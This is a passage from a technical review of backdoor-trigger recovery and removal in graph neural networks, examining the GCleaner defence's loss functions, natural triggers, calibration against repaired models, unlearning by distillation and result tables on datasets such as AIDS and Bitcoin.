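minimise over θ_g: Σ_p Σ_q max(0, T − cos(F(G′_p), F(G′_q)))

A pair now adds to the loss until its similarity reaches T and contributes nothing after that.

Suppose two graphs have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) after their least important nodes are removed. Suppose also that the trigger adds the same vector (s, s) to both, and that T is 0.9. This simplification ignores the messages between the trigger and its neighbours. For s = 1, the embeddings become (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 and both have length √5, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. The table gives the loss for this one pair.

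| s | Embeddings | Cosine | Loss as printed | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 0 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (3, 2) and (2, 3) | 0.92 | 1.82 | 0 |

Starting from s = 0, the search with the corrected loss increases s until it reaches a trigger that makes the graphs nearly indistinguishable. With the printed loss, s instead falls to −0.5, where the embeddings point in opposite directions.

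The slip probably came from combining two earlier formulas. DECREE defines its loss L as the negative cosine, averaged over all pairs, and requires L to be below β = −0.99. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which reimplements DECREE, enforces this with the penalty max(0, L − β), which for a single pair is max(0, 0.99 − cos). *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced the UGBA attack, keeps connected nodes similar with the penalty max(0, T − sim), where sim is the positive cosine. Equation 8 has the form of UGBA's penalty but uses DECREE's negative sign for the cosine.

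The error is most likely only in the text. The GCleaner paper uses the negative cosine correctly in a later formula for an attacker who tries to make triggered graphs dissimilar. The triggers recovered in the experiments also activated the backdoors, which would be hard to explain if the search had made the embeddings less similar.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe T as a threshold for the average similarity, but their formula applies it to each pair. This is stricter, because a single dissimilar pair adds to the loss even when the average is well above T. DECREE's value of 0.99 would be hard to meet on graphs, where the attackers' own triggers reached average similarities of only 0.79 to 0.91. The search would have to find a trigger that makes the graphs' embeddings more similar than the planted trigger does.

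### Searching without a target class

The loss contains no class label. Suppose the model in the two-graph example predicts class 1 when the first number in the embedding is larger and class 2 when the second is. A trigger that adds (5, 0) gives the embeddings (6, 0) and (5, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and moves both graphs into class 1. A trigger that adds (0, 5) gives the same similarity but moves both graphs into class 2, so the search could return either trigger. The defender can then insert the recovered trigger into clean graphs to see which class the model predicts.

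One search therefore replaces a scan of all the classes. This saves little time when there are only two to four classes. The greater benefit is that the defender no longer has to compare classes. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index relies on that comparison, so it fails when there are only two classes.

DECREE dropped the target class because an encoder has no classes to scan, and scanning a classifier built on the encoder can miss the backdoor. In one experiment, *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* used a backdoored encoder whose target was an image of the digit one from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Neural Cleanse flagged a classifier built on this encoder and trained on SVHN, because its anomaly index of 2.18 was above the threshold of 2. It missed the backdoor when the classifiers were trained on STL-10, which contains everyday objects and animals, and on the traffic signs of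 GTSRB, where the indices were 1.23 and 1.49. A scan could also miss the backdoor when someone downloads a pre-trained GNN and adds a classifier for a new task.

DECREE still measures the size of the trigger. It looks for the smallest patch that makes the embeddings similar enough, and it flags the encoder if that patch covers less than a tenth of the image. It detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. Size matters because a large enough patch works on any encoder. If the patch covers the whole image, all the inputs are identical.

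GCleaner limits the number of trigger nodes, but equation 6 does not limit their feature values. With a sum readout, a few nodes with very large feature values could dominate the embedding of every graph, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The trigger that adds (5, 0) in the example works this way and needs no backdoor. High similarity after the search is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. GCleaner treats the model as backdoored regardless of the similarity and unlearns whatever the search returns.

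Without a size penalty, there is also nothing in the loss to steer the search toward the attacker's region of the embedding space rather than any other. A backdoor should make that region easier to reach, and gradient descent may tend to find it first, but this is not guaranteed. Restricting the features to values that occur in the data would remove the most extreme alternatives. Penalizing how far the features move would too, but it would again require deciding how to weigh features against edges.

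A model can also contain several such regions. *BadImplant* (2026) plants multiple triggers with different target classes in one graph classifier, a case that GCleaner's evaluation does not cover. Because the loss pulls all the graphs towards each other, one run could recover at most one target.

### Whether the trigger's size matters

GCleaner fixes n in advance because Zhang, Zhu and colleagues expect message passing to concentrate a trigger's influence on one critical node, regardless of the trigger's size.

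Message passing does not generally gather the values on one node. In the three-node line, two rounds spread them over all the nodes. A better argument is that larger features can replace extra nodes under sum aggregation, and GCleaner's features can take any value. The replacement is only approximate in a model with several layers, because the extra nodes also exchange messages with one another.

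In an appendix, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the claim on AIDS with the random subgraph trigger. They ran the whole method with seven values of n and measured the ASR and clean accuracy after unlearning. With one trigger node, the ASR was still 23.13 percent and clean accuracy was 97.82 percent, compared with 6.64 percent and 95.37 percent in the main experiments on the same attack. At the largest n, clean accuracy was down to 80.64 percent, just above the 80 percent that a model would get by always predicting class 1.

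The appendix concludes that choosing the trigger size n well is critical. A trigger that is too small cannot reproduce what the model learned. One that is too large takes up much of a 16-node graph, and a model that learns to ignore it also learns to ignore ordinary structure.

The defender has no good way to choose n. Measuring the ASR requires the planted trigger, so the defender has only the clean accuracy to go on, and that was highest at n = 1, where nearly a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. The defender could reasonably increase n until accuracy starts to fall, but in this test accuracy had already dropped by more than a point at the second size, a change too small to detect with twenty or sixty graphs.

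The size of the planted trigger is less of a problem for GCleaner. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues varied it from 5 to 50 percent of the graph, larger triggers were somewhat easier to defend against. Neural Cleanse's outlier test, by contrast, misses large triggers. GCleaner doesn't use such a test, and a larger trigger presumably changes the embeddings more.

### In what sense the result is universal

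Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' generator takes node features as input, so it can produce a different trigger for every graph, although they call the trigger they recover universal. UGBA uses a generator with the same equations to attack node classifiers, and *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* calls the resulting triggers adaptive because each one is fitted to the node it attaches to.

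This freedom could undermine the search. In the earlier example with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), suppose that the least important nodes are carbon atoms in the first graph and oxygen atoms in the second. The generator could learn to add (0, 1) when its input is carbon and (1, 0) when its input is oxygen. Both embeddings would then become (1, 1), giving a cosine of 1. A fixed trigger that adds (1, 1) to both changes the embeddings more but gives a cosine of only 0.8. The adaptive solution does not depend on a backdoor, since it just cancels the difference between the graphs. Xi and colleagues' fully adapted search had a similar problem.

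GCleaner's generator has less freedom than that search did. It uses the same weights for every graph, and its only input is the features of the nodes it replaces, which the explainer chose because they are weak evidence of the graph's class. If most of those nodes were carbon atoms, as in some sets of molecules, the generator would receive nearly the same input each time and would have to return nearly the same trigger. With more varied features, it could fit the trigger more closely to each graph.

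The loss requires all the triggered graphs to end up close together in the embedding space, so the trigger's effect must be universal. The graphs also share the generator's weights, and therefore the rule for making triggers, but the pattern itself can differ from graph to graph. This helps a defender facing GTA, which may not use a single pattern, but against a fixed trigger the extra freedom only adds ways for the search to fail.

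Trained generators may produce triggers that vary little, as Liu and colleagues found for GTA and DPGBA on citation networks. UGBA's triggers varied more, perhaps because its training rewards a match between each trigger and the node it attaches to. GCleaner's loss has no such term, so its output could well collapse to a single pattern, though this is a conjecture.

A defender could test whether one fixed pattern is enough by inserting the trigger generated for one graph into all the others and checking that the similarity stays high. If it drops, the search has found graph-specific changes, which may or may not use the backdoor. The defender could instead start by optimising a single X_t and A_t for all graphs, and use the generator only if that fails.

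No method from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried to recover triggers from a trained GNN alone. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, some of whom also worked on GCleaner, repair the model without recovering the trigger, by aligning its internal layers with those of a fine-tuned copy. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* and Liu and colleagues identify trigger nodes, but both methods need the poisoned training graph.

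## Whether a recovered pattern is the planted trigger

A search can find a pattern that makes a backdoored model predict the target class but is not the attacker's trigger. Whether that counts as success depends on what the defender needs the pattern for.

### Four standards of success

A recovered trigger could match the planted one in four ways:

- Same subgraph: it has the same edges and node features.
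- Similar embeddings: it moves graphs to nearly the same place in the embedding space.
- Same effect on predictions: it also sends graphs to the target class, so it has a high ASR of its own.
- Removal: once the defender trains the model to ignore it, the planted trigger stops working too.

A pattern can fail only the first standard. For example, adding an edge to the three-node line can give the same total after one round as changing a feature. A classifier that receives only this total gives the same output for both changes, so retraining it to ignore one also makes it ignore the other.

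A recovered pattern can also meet one of the other standards and fail another. Suppose a model's embedding has two numbers, and the model predicts the target class when their sum exceeds 5. An ordinary graph has the embedding (1, 1), and adding the planted trigger changes the embedding to (6, 1).

| Pattern in the graph | Embedding | Sum | Target class predicted | Cosine with the planted trigger's embedding |
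|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | (6, 1) | 7 | Yes | 1 |
| Pattern A | (1, 6) | 7 | Yes | 0.32 |
| Pattern B | (3, 0.5) | 3.5 | No | 1 |

Pattern A has the same effect as the planted trigger but a very different embedding. If the defender unlearns A by making the model ignore the second number, the planted trigger still works, because its first number exceeds 5 by itself. Pattern B has no effect on the prediction but gets a perfect similarity score, because the cosine ignores the length of a vector.

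A defender with only the model can check just one of these standards, the effect on predictions, by inserting the recovered trigger into clean graphs. The other three require the planted trigger. Researchers who plant their own backdoors can check all four, though they rarely do.

Work on images has paid more attention to whether the recovered pattern resembles the planted one. In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter (2023) recover a trigger from a single clean image. They report separately that its ASR is close to 100 percent and that it closely resembles the true trigger. When Wang, Mei and colleagues ran UNICORN on a model with a patch trigger, the recovered patch was not identical to the planted one, but it had the same colour, was in the same corner and still activated the backdoor.

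For a small graph trigger, even an exact match in topology would be weak evidence that the recovered pattern is the planted one. A three-node trigger on the AIDS dataset has only a handful of possible topologies, and a search could easily find the right one by chance, so the features would have to match too.

### GCleaner's comparison of placements

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues measured all the standards except the first. They ran GCleaner on the AIDS dataset with four ways of choosing the nodes that the recovered trigger replaces. One chose nodes at random, and the other three used explainers to avoid important nodes: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer (which trains one network to explain many predictions) and SubgraphX (which searches for an important subgraph). When an explainer returned a subgraph instead of a score for each node, they put the trigger on random nodes outside that subgraph.

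The similarity in the table is the cosine between the embeddings of graphs with the planted trigger and those of graphs with the recovered one. The last column is the planted trigger's ASR after unlearning. Before unlearning, this ASR was between 95 and 99 percent.

| Attack | Placement in the search | Similarity | ASR of recovered trigger (%) | ASR of planted trigger after unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
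| Random subgraph | Random | 0.685 | 95.76 | 15.25 |
| Random subgraph | GNNExplainer | 0.625 | 98.35 | 6.64 |
| Random subgraph | PGExplainer | 0.691 | 100.00 | 5.93 |
| Random subgraph | SubgraphX | 0.634 | 87.42 | 7.32 |
| GTA | Random | 0.814 | 100.00 | 17.54 |
| GTA | GNNExplainer | 0.624 | 100.00 | 2.04 |
| GTA | PGExplainer | 0.557 | 100.00 | 7.02 |
| GTA | SubgraphX | 0.659 | 98.17 | 2.18 |
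| Explainer-placed subgraph | Random | 0.761 | 88.63 | 19.14 |
| Explainer-placed subgraph | GNNExplainer | 0.687 | 97.73 | 6.81 |
| Explainer-placed subgraph | PGExplainer | 0.728 | 97.74 | 4.39 |
| Explainer-placed subgraph | SubgraphX | 0.713 | 91.35 | 4.50 |
| Motif | Random | 0.564 | 82.20 | 30.78 |
| Motif | GNNExplainer | 0.636 | 79.66 | 4.08 |
| Motif | PGExplainer | 0.603 | 93.22 | 5.13 |
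| Motif | SubgraphX | 0.602 | 94.08 | 3.18 |

Random placement left an attack success rate of 15 to 31 percent, while no explainer left more than 7.4 percent. The test set has only about 80 graphs outside the target class, so the difference between 17.54 and 2.04 percent for GTA is about a dozen graphs. But the explainers beat random placement in all twelve comparisons, so their advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

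In the table, neither a recovered trigger's similarity nor its ASR predicts how well unlearning it removes the backdoor. Against GTA, random placement gave the highest similarity in the table and a recovered trigger that worked every time, yet unlearning that trigger was much less effective than unlearning the one found with GNNExplainer. The recovered trigger with the lowest ASR, 79.66 percent against the motif attack, led to one of the better removals. Averaged over the four attacks, similarity was 0.71 for random placement and about 0.65 for the three explainers. Across all sixteen rows, the correlation between similarity and the remaining ASR is 0.12, whereas it would be clearly negative if similarity were a good sign of removal.

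One reason may be that triggered graphs lie close to ordinary graphs of the target class, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues observe. A pattern that only makes a graph resemble ordinary members of that class would therefore also bring it closer to graphs carrying the planted trigger.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that when the search places candidate triggers on random nodes, it may find a naturally occurring perturbation that changes predictions but does not represent the backdoor. This is plausible because a trigger that lands on important nodes can change the prediction by deleting evidence the model relies on. However, the experiment does not test this explanation directly. If the recovered trigger was also placed on random nodes during unlearning, the model may have been learning to ignore the loss of important nodes, which could have weakened the backdoor removal even if the recovered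 trigger was accurate.

### Patterns that nobody planted

A natural universal perturbation is a pattern that changes many of a model's predictions even though nobody planted it. The clearest evidence of such patterns in graph models comes from node classification. Zang, Xie and colleagues (*Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks*, 2020) looked for a few nodes, called anchors, that could change the prediction for almost any other node in the same graph. To attack a node, they flipped its connection to every anchor, adding the edge if it was missing and removing it if it existed.

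The search keeps a number between 0 and 1 for every node in the graph, starting at 0. It goes through the labelled training nodes one at a time. If the current numbers don't change the model's prediction for a node, the search computes the smallest adjustment that would push that node into the nearest other class and adds it to the numbers. After each pass, nodes with numbers above 0.5 become the anchors. The search also limits the overall size of the numbers, which keeps the anchors few.

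On a clean graph convolutional network trained on Cora, about eight anchors changed 84 percent of predictions on average, and in one run six anchors changed 80.5 percent. Zang and colleagues had not set a target class, but the anchors usually all belonged to one class, and 99.9 percent of the changed predictions went to that class. A defender who saw only these results could easily mistake them for evidence of a backdoor.

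The cause seems to be ordinary message passing. An average Cora node has about four neighbours, so eight new neighbours from one class can outweigh them. Zang and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which picks a class and uses the nodes that the model assigns to it most confidently. This changed 79.6 percent of predictions, while randomly chosen nodes changed 22 percent. On a denser network of political blogs, where nodes average 27 neighbours, 27 anchors changed only 43 percent of predictions.

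Such an effect can depend only loosely on the exact pattern. A follow-up, *GUAP* (Zang, Chen and Yuan, 2023), added 29 new nodes to Cora instead of using existing ones, gave them random but realistic features and optimised their edges. This changed 91.42 percent of predictions. With newly drawn features and the same edges, the figure was 91.41 percent. A search that returned the second set of nodes instead of the first would fail a standard that requires the same subgraph, even though the two sets are almost equally effective. The edges mattered far more, since a similar number of random edges changed only 58 percent of predictions.

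Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks*, came closer to a real backdoor search. They studied encoders trained without labels, on which a user later builds a classifier. To find what they call a natural backdoor, they left a clean encoder unchanged and optimised the features of one new node, changing at most 15 percent of them. They wanted any node attached to it to get an embedding similar to those of a few nodes from a chosen class. Across five datasets and three ways of training the encoder, the attack success rate was between 64.5 and 100 percent.

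For comparison, they also planted triggers by poisoning the training data, with up to 30 percent of the new node's features changed.

| Training method on Cora | ASR of planted trigger (%) | ASR of natural trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 96.2 | 98.5 |
| GCA | 100 | 98.7 |
| CCA-SSG | 73.3 | 94.5 |

In two of the three cases, the natural trigger worked better than the planted one. A high ASR therefore doesn't prove that anyone tampered with a model. The result also matters for GCleaner, which also searches by making embeddings similar, but without the examples of the target class that the search for natural triggers had.

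All these experiments are on node classification, where a node attached directly to its victim strongly influences it. In graph classification, the readout combines the trigger with every other node in the graph, so natural triggers could be weaker. But GCleaner replaces about a fifth of the nodes in an average graph and puts no limit on their features, so it can search a wide range of patterns for a natural trigger.

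Image models have natural triggers too. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) scanned 56 ordinary image and text models from the internet and found 315 natural triggers, at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9 percent of the image made one model assign 93.82 percent of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to the same class. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6 percent. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90 percent of the test reviews.

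Small size alone does not prove that a recovered trigger was planted, because a natural trigger can be smaller than a planted one. Tao and colleagues attribute natural triggers mainly to the composition of the training data. In *Pick your Poison*, Neural Cleanse recovered an aeroplane-like pattern for the aeroplane class that had a near-perfect success rate, although nobody had planted a trigger for that class. This result fits Tao and colleagues' explanation, since the search had found what the class normally looks like.

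An attacker can exploit a natural trigger as easily as a planted one, so removing a natural trigger may still be worthwhile. The distinction matters when the defender wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, or assumes that unlearning the recovered pattern has removed the attacker's trigger.

### Calibrating the search with a repaired copy

*Pick your Poison* proposes steering the search away from natural triggers. The defender first copies the suspect model and repairs the copy without knowing the trigger. The repair trains the copy on trusted images, keeping its weights close to the original's but pushing its internal features away. A planted trigger should then fail on the repaired copy, while a natural one should still work because the two models are otherwise much alike.

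Let f be the suspect model, f* the repaired copy, x a clean image with the correct class y_x, and y the candidate target class. The calibrated search looks for a trigger t that minimises

ℓ(y, f(x ⊕ t)) + ℓ(y_x, f*(x ⊕ t))

The first term is small when the suspect model predicts the candidate class, and the second is small when the repaired copy still classifies the image correctly. A pattern that just looks like an aeroplane would make the first term small but not the second.

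The algorithm then scores each class, but the printed formula appears to be wrong. It subtracts the repaired copy's accuracy on the triggered images from the share of those images that the suspect model assigns to y. A planted trigger should make both numbers high, so they cancel out. Subtracting the share that the repaired copy assigns to y would work, as these invented percentages show.

| | Planted trigger | Natural trigger |
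|---|---|---|
| Suspect model predicts y | 98 | 95 |
| Repaired copy predicts y | 3 | 90 |
| Repaired copy is correct | 92 | 8 |
| Score as printed | 6 | 87 |
| Difference in the rate of predicting y | 95 | 5 |

The experiments probably used a working score, because the method detected backdoors. For patch triggers, it did better than Neural Cleanse at every number of poisoned images. Its AUC (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.65 to 0.76 across six attacks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it was at least 0.95 for four attacks but only 0.63 and 0.55 for the other two. Calibration helps, but a defender would still make many mistakes on CIFAR-10.

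Neural Cleanse and the calibrated search often detected backdoors in larger models but failed to reconstruct the triggers well enough for a repair. In smaller models, Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, but when it found one, the trigger it recovered was close to the original. In the repair experiments on CIFAR-10, the defender had trusted images equal to 5 percent of the training data and could lose at most two points of accuracy. Unlearning the trigger that Neural Cleanse recovered left an attack success rate of 10 percent for a simple patch and 79 percent for a trigger blended into the image. *Pick your Poison* attributes such failures to the recovered triggers being too unlike the real ones.

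Calibration depends on how well the repair removes the backdoor. If the backdoor survives in the repaired copy, the planted trigger works on both models and looks natural. With trusted data equal to 1 percent of the training set, the repair left an attack success rate of at most 4 percent on CIFAR-10 but up to 48 percent on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the repair needed 2.5 percent to bring the success rate of every attack down to 5 percent or less.

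The same idea could apply to graphs, since it needs only a second model and an extra term in the loss. GCleaner already fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model for its unlearning step. But ordinary fine-tuning weakens graph backdoors only slowly, so a calibrated search would need a copy that has been repaired more thoroughly.

### The missing control on clean models

Running a search on models without a backdoor would show how often it returns natural triggers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report no such test of GCleaner. Their similarity measurements include a clean model, in which inserting a trigger made little difference. But that trigger was not optimised for the clean model, whereas the search adjusts its pattern until the similarity is high, so it might succeed on a clean model too.

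Other evaluations, including those of Neural Cleanse and its adaptation by Xi and colleagues, did use clean models. According to *BEAGLE* (2023), each TrojAI round mixed clean and backdoored models, for example 500 of each.

A defender using GCleaner would want to know the similarity and ASR that the search reaches on, say, twenty clean models with the same trigger size and the same clean graphs. If those recovered triggers also had an ASR above 90 percent, the high rates in the AIDS table would not show whether the search had found the backdoors. As a control for the removal, the researchers could take a pattern recovered from a clean model, unlearn it in a backdoored one and measure the planted trigger's ASR. If the rate fell as far as it does after unlearning a pattern recovered from the backdoored model, unlearning would be working by making the model more robust in general, and recovering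 the particular trigger would matter little. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe recovery as discovering a universal perturbation that biases the model, and unlearning as training the model to withstand it.

The missing control matters more for the AIDS dataset, because 1,600 of its 2,000 graphs belong to the target class. A model that followed these proportions would usually assign a graph with no evidence either way to that class. A recovered trigger may therefore only have to weaken the evidence for the smaller class. The larger class was also easier to reach in Xi and colleagues' one benign model.

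The imbalance also favours GCleaner's search in particular, because its loss rewards only similar embeddings. The easiest way to make all the graphs similar is probably to move the few class 0 graphs towards the many class 1 graphs, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Since class 1 is also the attacker's target, the search could find the right class because of the imbalance rather than the backdoor.

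Making class 0 the target, as Xi and colleagues did on AIDS, would remove this advantage. Bitcoin and COLLAB would also be harder tests, because the target class is the smallest in each dataset, but the comparison of placements covers only AIDS.

### Typical graphs and triggers

Some explanation methods look similar to trigger inversion because they also search a trained model for a pattern linked to a class. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, generate a graph that makes the model as confident as possible in a chosen class c:

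G* = argmax over G of P(f(G) = c)

The result is a whole graph that shows what the model associates with the class. In trigger inversion, the pattern is added to existing graphs and has to override their evidence for other classes.

Suppose a model adds up the evidence for class 1 and predicts that class when the total is above 0. A ring of atoms typical of class 1 contributes 2, a planted trigger contributes 10, and a class 0 graph has a total of −4. The model assigns the ring by itself to class 1, so XGNN could return it. Inserting the ring into the class 0 graph, without removing anything, raises the total only to −2 and leaves the prediction unchanged, whereas inserting the trigger instead raises it to 6 and changes the prediction to class 1.

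XGNN could still help a defender find a trigger. In this example, a graph containing the trigger has a higher total than one containing the ring, so a thorough search for the most confident prediction would select the graph with the trigger. The defender could then insert parts of that graph into graphs from other classes and see which parts change the prediction. Natural triggers would also change it, so this test would narrow down the candidates but not show whether they were planted.

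XGNN's way of building graphs may be more useful for trigger recovery than its objective. Its generator starts from a single node and adds one edge at a time, either between existing nodes or to a new node from a fixed list of types. Because these steps are discrete, Yuan and colleagues train the generator by reinforcement learning, with rewards for raising the probability of the class being explained and for obeying rules such as the number of bonds an atom can form. A trigger search built this way would produce only whole edges and atoms, so its output would not need rounding.

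## Making recovered triggers robust and using them for removal

A recovered trigger that differs from the planted one may still help a defender remove the backdoor. How far the defender can rely on it depends on its robustness, meaning how well it stays useful when the input graph, the model's architecture, the kind of attack or the supply of clean data changes. The attacker may also expect the search and train the model to resist it.

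### Which design choices help

GCleaner has a design choice that helps with each of the first four conditions, but not with the last.

| What varies | What helps in GCleaner |
|---|---|
| Input graph | The search compares embeddings across many graphs and puts the trigger on each graph's least important nodes |
| Architecture | The search needs only embeddings and gradients, and GNNExplainer works with any GNN |
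| Kind of attack | The search assumes no target class, and its generator can produce both edges and features |
| Supply of clean data | A fine-tuned copy of the model supplies detailed outputs to learn from |
| Attacker who expects the search | Nothing specific, only the assumption that a working trigger makes embeddings similar |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested four architectures: GIN, the graph convolutional network, GraphSAGE and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The ASR after treatment was below 8 percent on all four. They ran the whole method separately on each architecture, so the result shows that the method works across these architectures, but not that a trigger recovered from one model would work on another.

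All four attacks in the evaluation insert a subgraph. Their triggers include fixed subgraphs, motifs and GTA's adaptive triggers, but none of the attacks changes only node features.

### How GCleaner unlearns the trigger

Once the search has returned a trigger, GCleaner makes two copies of the suspect model. It fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on the clean graphs and then freezes it. It then trains the other copy, the student, which still has the backdoor, on the teacher's outputs. This training is called knowledge distillation, and it turns the student into the repaired model.

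Write G for a clean graph, G′ for the same graph with the recovered trigger, F_s for the student and F_t for the teacher. Each model outputs logits, the raw class scores before their conversion to probabilities. Equation 9 of the GCleaner paper defines the loss as

L_unlearn = ‖F_s(G′) − F_s(G)‖² + ‖F_s(G) − F_t(G)‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences. The left-hand part, the trigger term, is small when the student gives the same output with and without the trigger. The right-hand part, the teacher term, is small when the student agrees with the teacher on clean graphs. The teacher may still have a working backdoor, but it never receives a graph with the trigger, so the backdoor has little effect on what it teaches.

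Suppose there are two classes, and both models give a clean graph the logits (3, 1). With the trigger, the student's logits are (0, 5), so it predicts class 1 instead of class 0. The student can bring its logits with and without the trigger closer together in two ways.

| Student | Clean graph | With the trigger | Trigger term | Teacher term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | (3, 1) | (0, 5) | 25 | 0 |
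| After changing its clean output | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 0 | 25 |
| After changing its triggered output | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The trigger term alone cannot distinguish between the last two rows. The teacher term makes the repair in the last row the better solution.

Message passing complicates the repair because it spreads the trigger's influence to ordinary nodes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues therefore also use Grad-CAM, a technique originally used to show which regions of an image a model relies on, to compare what happens inside the student. At each layer, a feature's weight is the gradient of a class's score with respect to that feature, averaged across the nodes. A node's heat is the weighted sum of its features, with negative sums replaced by 0.

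For example, suppose a layer has two features with weights 0.5 and −1. A node with features (4, 0) has a heat of 2, and a node with features (0, 3) has a heat of 0 because its weighted sum, −3, is negative. If a trigger node with features (8, 1) replaces the second node, the heat at that position rises to 3. The trigger replaces nodes instead of adding them, so the two heat maps have the same length and the method can compare them node by node.

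Writing H_l for the student's heat map at layer l, equation 14 gives the full loss:

L_total = L_unlearn + λ Σ_l ‖H_l(G′) − H_l(G)‖

The sum runs over the layers, and λ sets the weight given to the heat maps. The paper gives the default λ as 0.5 in one place and 1 in another. Because the recovered trigger sits on nodes that contributed little to the prediction, matching the clean heat map mostly means relying little on the trigger's nodes.

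Training runs for 30 passes over the clean graphs, although about ten are usually enough to lower the ASR. With the default amount of data, all sixty AIDS graphs fit into one batch, so 30 passes make only 30 updates to the model.

### Results on four datasets

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared GCleaner with three other defences. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), an image method, identifies training examples whose loss falls unusually fast and makes the model forget them. Unlike GCleaner, it therefore needs the poisoned training data. Pruning removes nodes whose features are unlike their neighbours', and randomized smoothing removes parts of the graph at random. The table shows the ASR followed by clean accuracy, as percentages averaged over the four attacks.

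| Dataset | No defence | ABL | Pruning | Smoothing | GCleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 85.2 / 68.9 | 21.1 / 64.5 | 31.2 / 60.5 | 29.3 / 65.7 | 1.1 / 67.8 |
| COLLAB | 80.4 / 79.2 | 26.5 / 74.8 | 36.0 / 67.5 | 36.3 / 72.7 | 3.2 / 77.9 |
| AIDS | 96.9 / 96.9 | 39.1 / 95.5 | 86.6 / 85.8 | 64.9 / 90.4 | 4.9 / 95.4 |
| Fingerprint | 97.8 / 60.9 | 14.5 / 53.8 | 37.7 / 50.1 | 69.1 / 53.7 | 5.5 / 59.8 |

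GCleaner brought the ASR below 7 percent in all sixteen combinations of dataset and attack. Clean accuracy fell most with GTA on AIDS, from 97.33 to 94.64 percent, while the ASR fell from 99.02 to 2.04 percent, which is one or two successful attacks.

These results are strong evidence that GCleaner stops the planted triggers tested here, but weaker evidence that the repaired models behave like clean ones, because the comparison leaves out a clean model's ASR. On Bitcoin, the random subgraph attack had an ASR of zero after treatment, which may be lower than a clean model's if the repaired model predicts the target class less often. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that unlearning somewhat lowered accuracy on the target class, though using the heat maps made the drop smaller.

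The comparison also omits the simplest baseline, fine-tuning alone. GCleaner's teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model, so reporting the teacher's ASR would have shown how much the recovered trigger adds beyond fine-tuning.

Removal also depends on the strength of the original backdoor. In tests on the AIDS dataset with 1 to 9 percent of training graphs poisoned, GCleaner did best above 7 percent. The paper's explanation is that a stronger backdoor is easier to recover accurately. A weaker backdoor may therefore be harder to remove, even though it is less reliable for the attacker.

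### How much the heat maps contribute

An ablation on the AIDS dataset, using the random subgraph attack, tested what each term of the loss does by removing terms.

| Terms in the loss | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (no unlearning) | 95.84 | 97.14 |
| Trigger term | 9.74 | 79.12 |
| Trigger and teacher terms | 13.01 | 92.41 |
| Both terms and the heat maps | 6.64 | 95.37 |

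The trigger term accounts for most of the drop in ASR, but it also greatly reduces accuracy. The low ASR in that row is partly misleading, because the model had partly learned to avoid the target class. Only a tenth of the triggered class 0 graphs were assigned to class 1, and the trigger term makes outputs with and without the trigger agree, so the model probably classified most clean class 0 graphs correctly as well. Most of its errors must then have been on class 1 graphs, about a quarter of which it now assigned to class 0.

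Adding the teacher term restored most of the accuracy, and adding the heat maps improved both measures. An earlier version of the method pulled the student's output on triggered graphs towards the teacher's output instead of the student's own clean output. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that this worked less well, and they suggest the student's clean output is a better target because it improves during training.

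They also replaced Grad-CAM with other ways of scoring nodes. The averages over the four attacks on AIDS are as follows.

| Source of the heat maps | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No heat maps | 12.0 | 90.7 |
| GNNExplainer | 10.9 | 92.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 6.4 | 90.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.5 | 92.8 |
| Grad-CAM at every layer | 4.9 | 95.4 |

The heat maps lowered the ASR by 7 points, or about six test graphs per attack, and raised clean accuracy by nearly 5 points, or about nineteen graphs out of 400. GNNExplainer, which works well for placing the trigger during the search, was the least effective source against the backdoor. Against the random subgraph, it even raised the ASR from 13.01 to 16.95 percent. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to GNNExplainer changing the input and observing the output, whereas the other three methods use gradients, which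 measure the model's internal response directly. Grad-CAM's advantage over the other gradient methods is harder to interpret, because GCleaner's version also combines several layers instead of using one.

### How much clean data is enough

The GCleaner abstract highlights a result with only 1 percent of clean data, but the main results use 3 percent. The attack success rate is below 7 percent everywhere with 3 percent of clean data, and below 10 percent on all four datasets with 1 percent. More data gave better results across the tested range of 1 to 10 percent.

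| Dataset | Graphs at 1 percent | Graphs at 3 percent | Graphs at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 17 | 50 | 166 |
| Bitcoin | 12 | 35 | 117 |
| AIDS | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| COLLAB | 50 | 150 | 500 |

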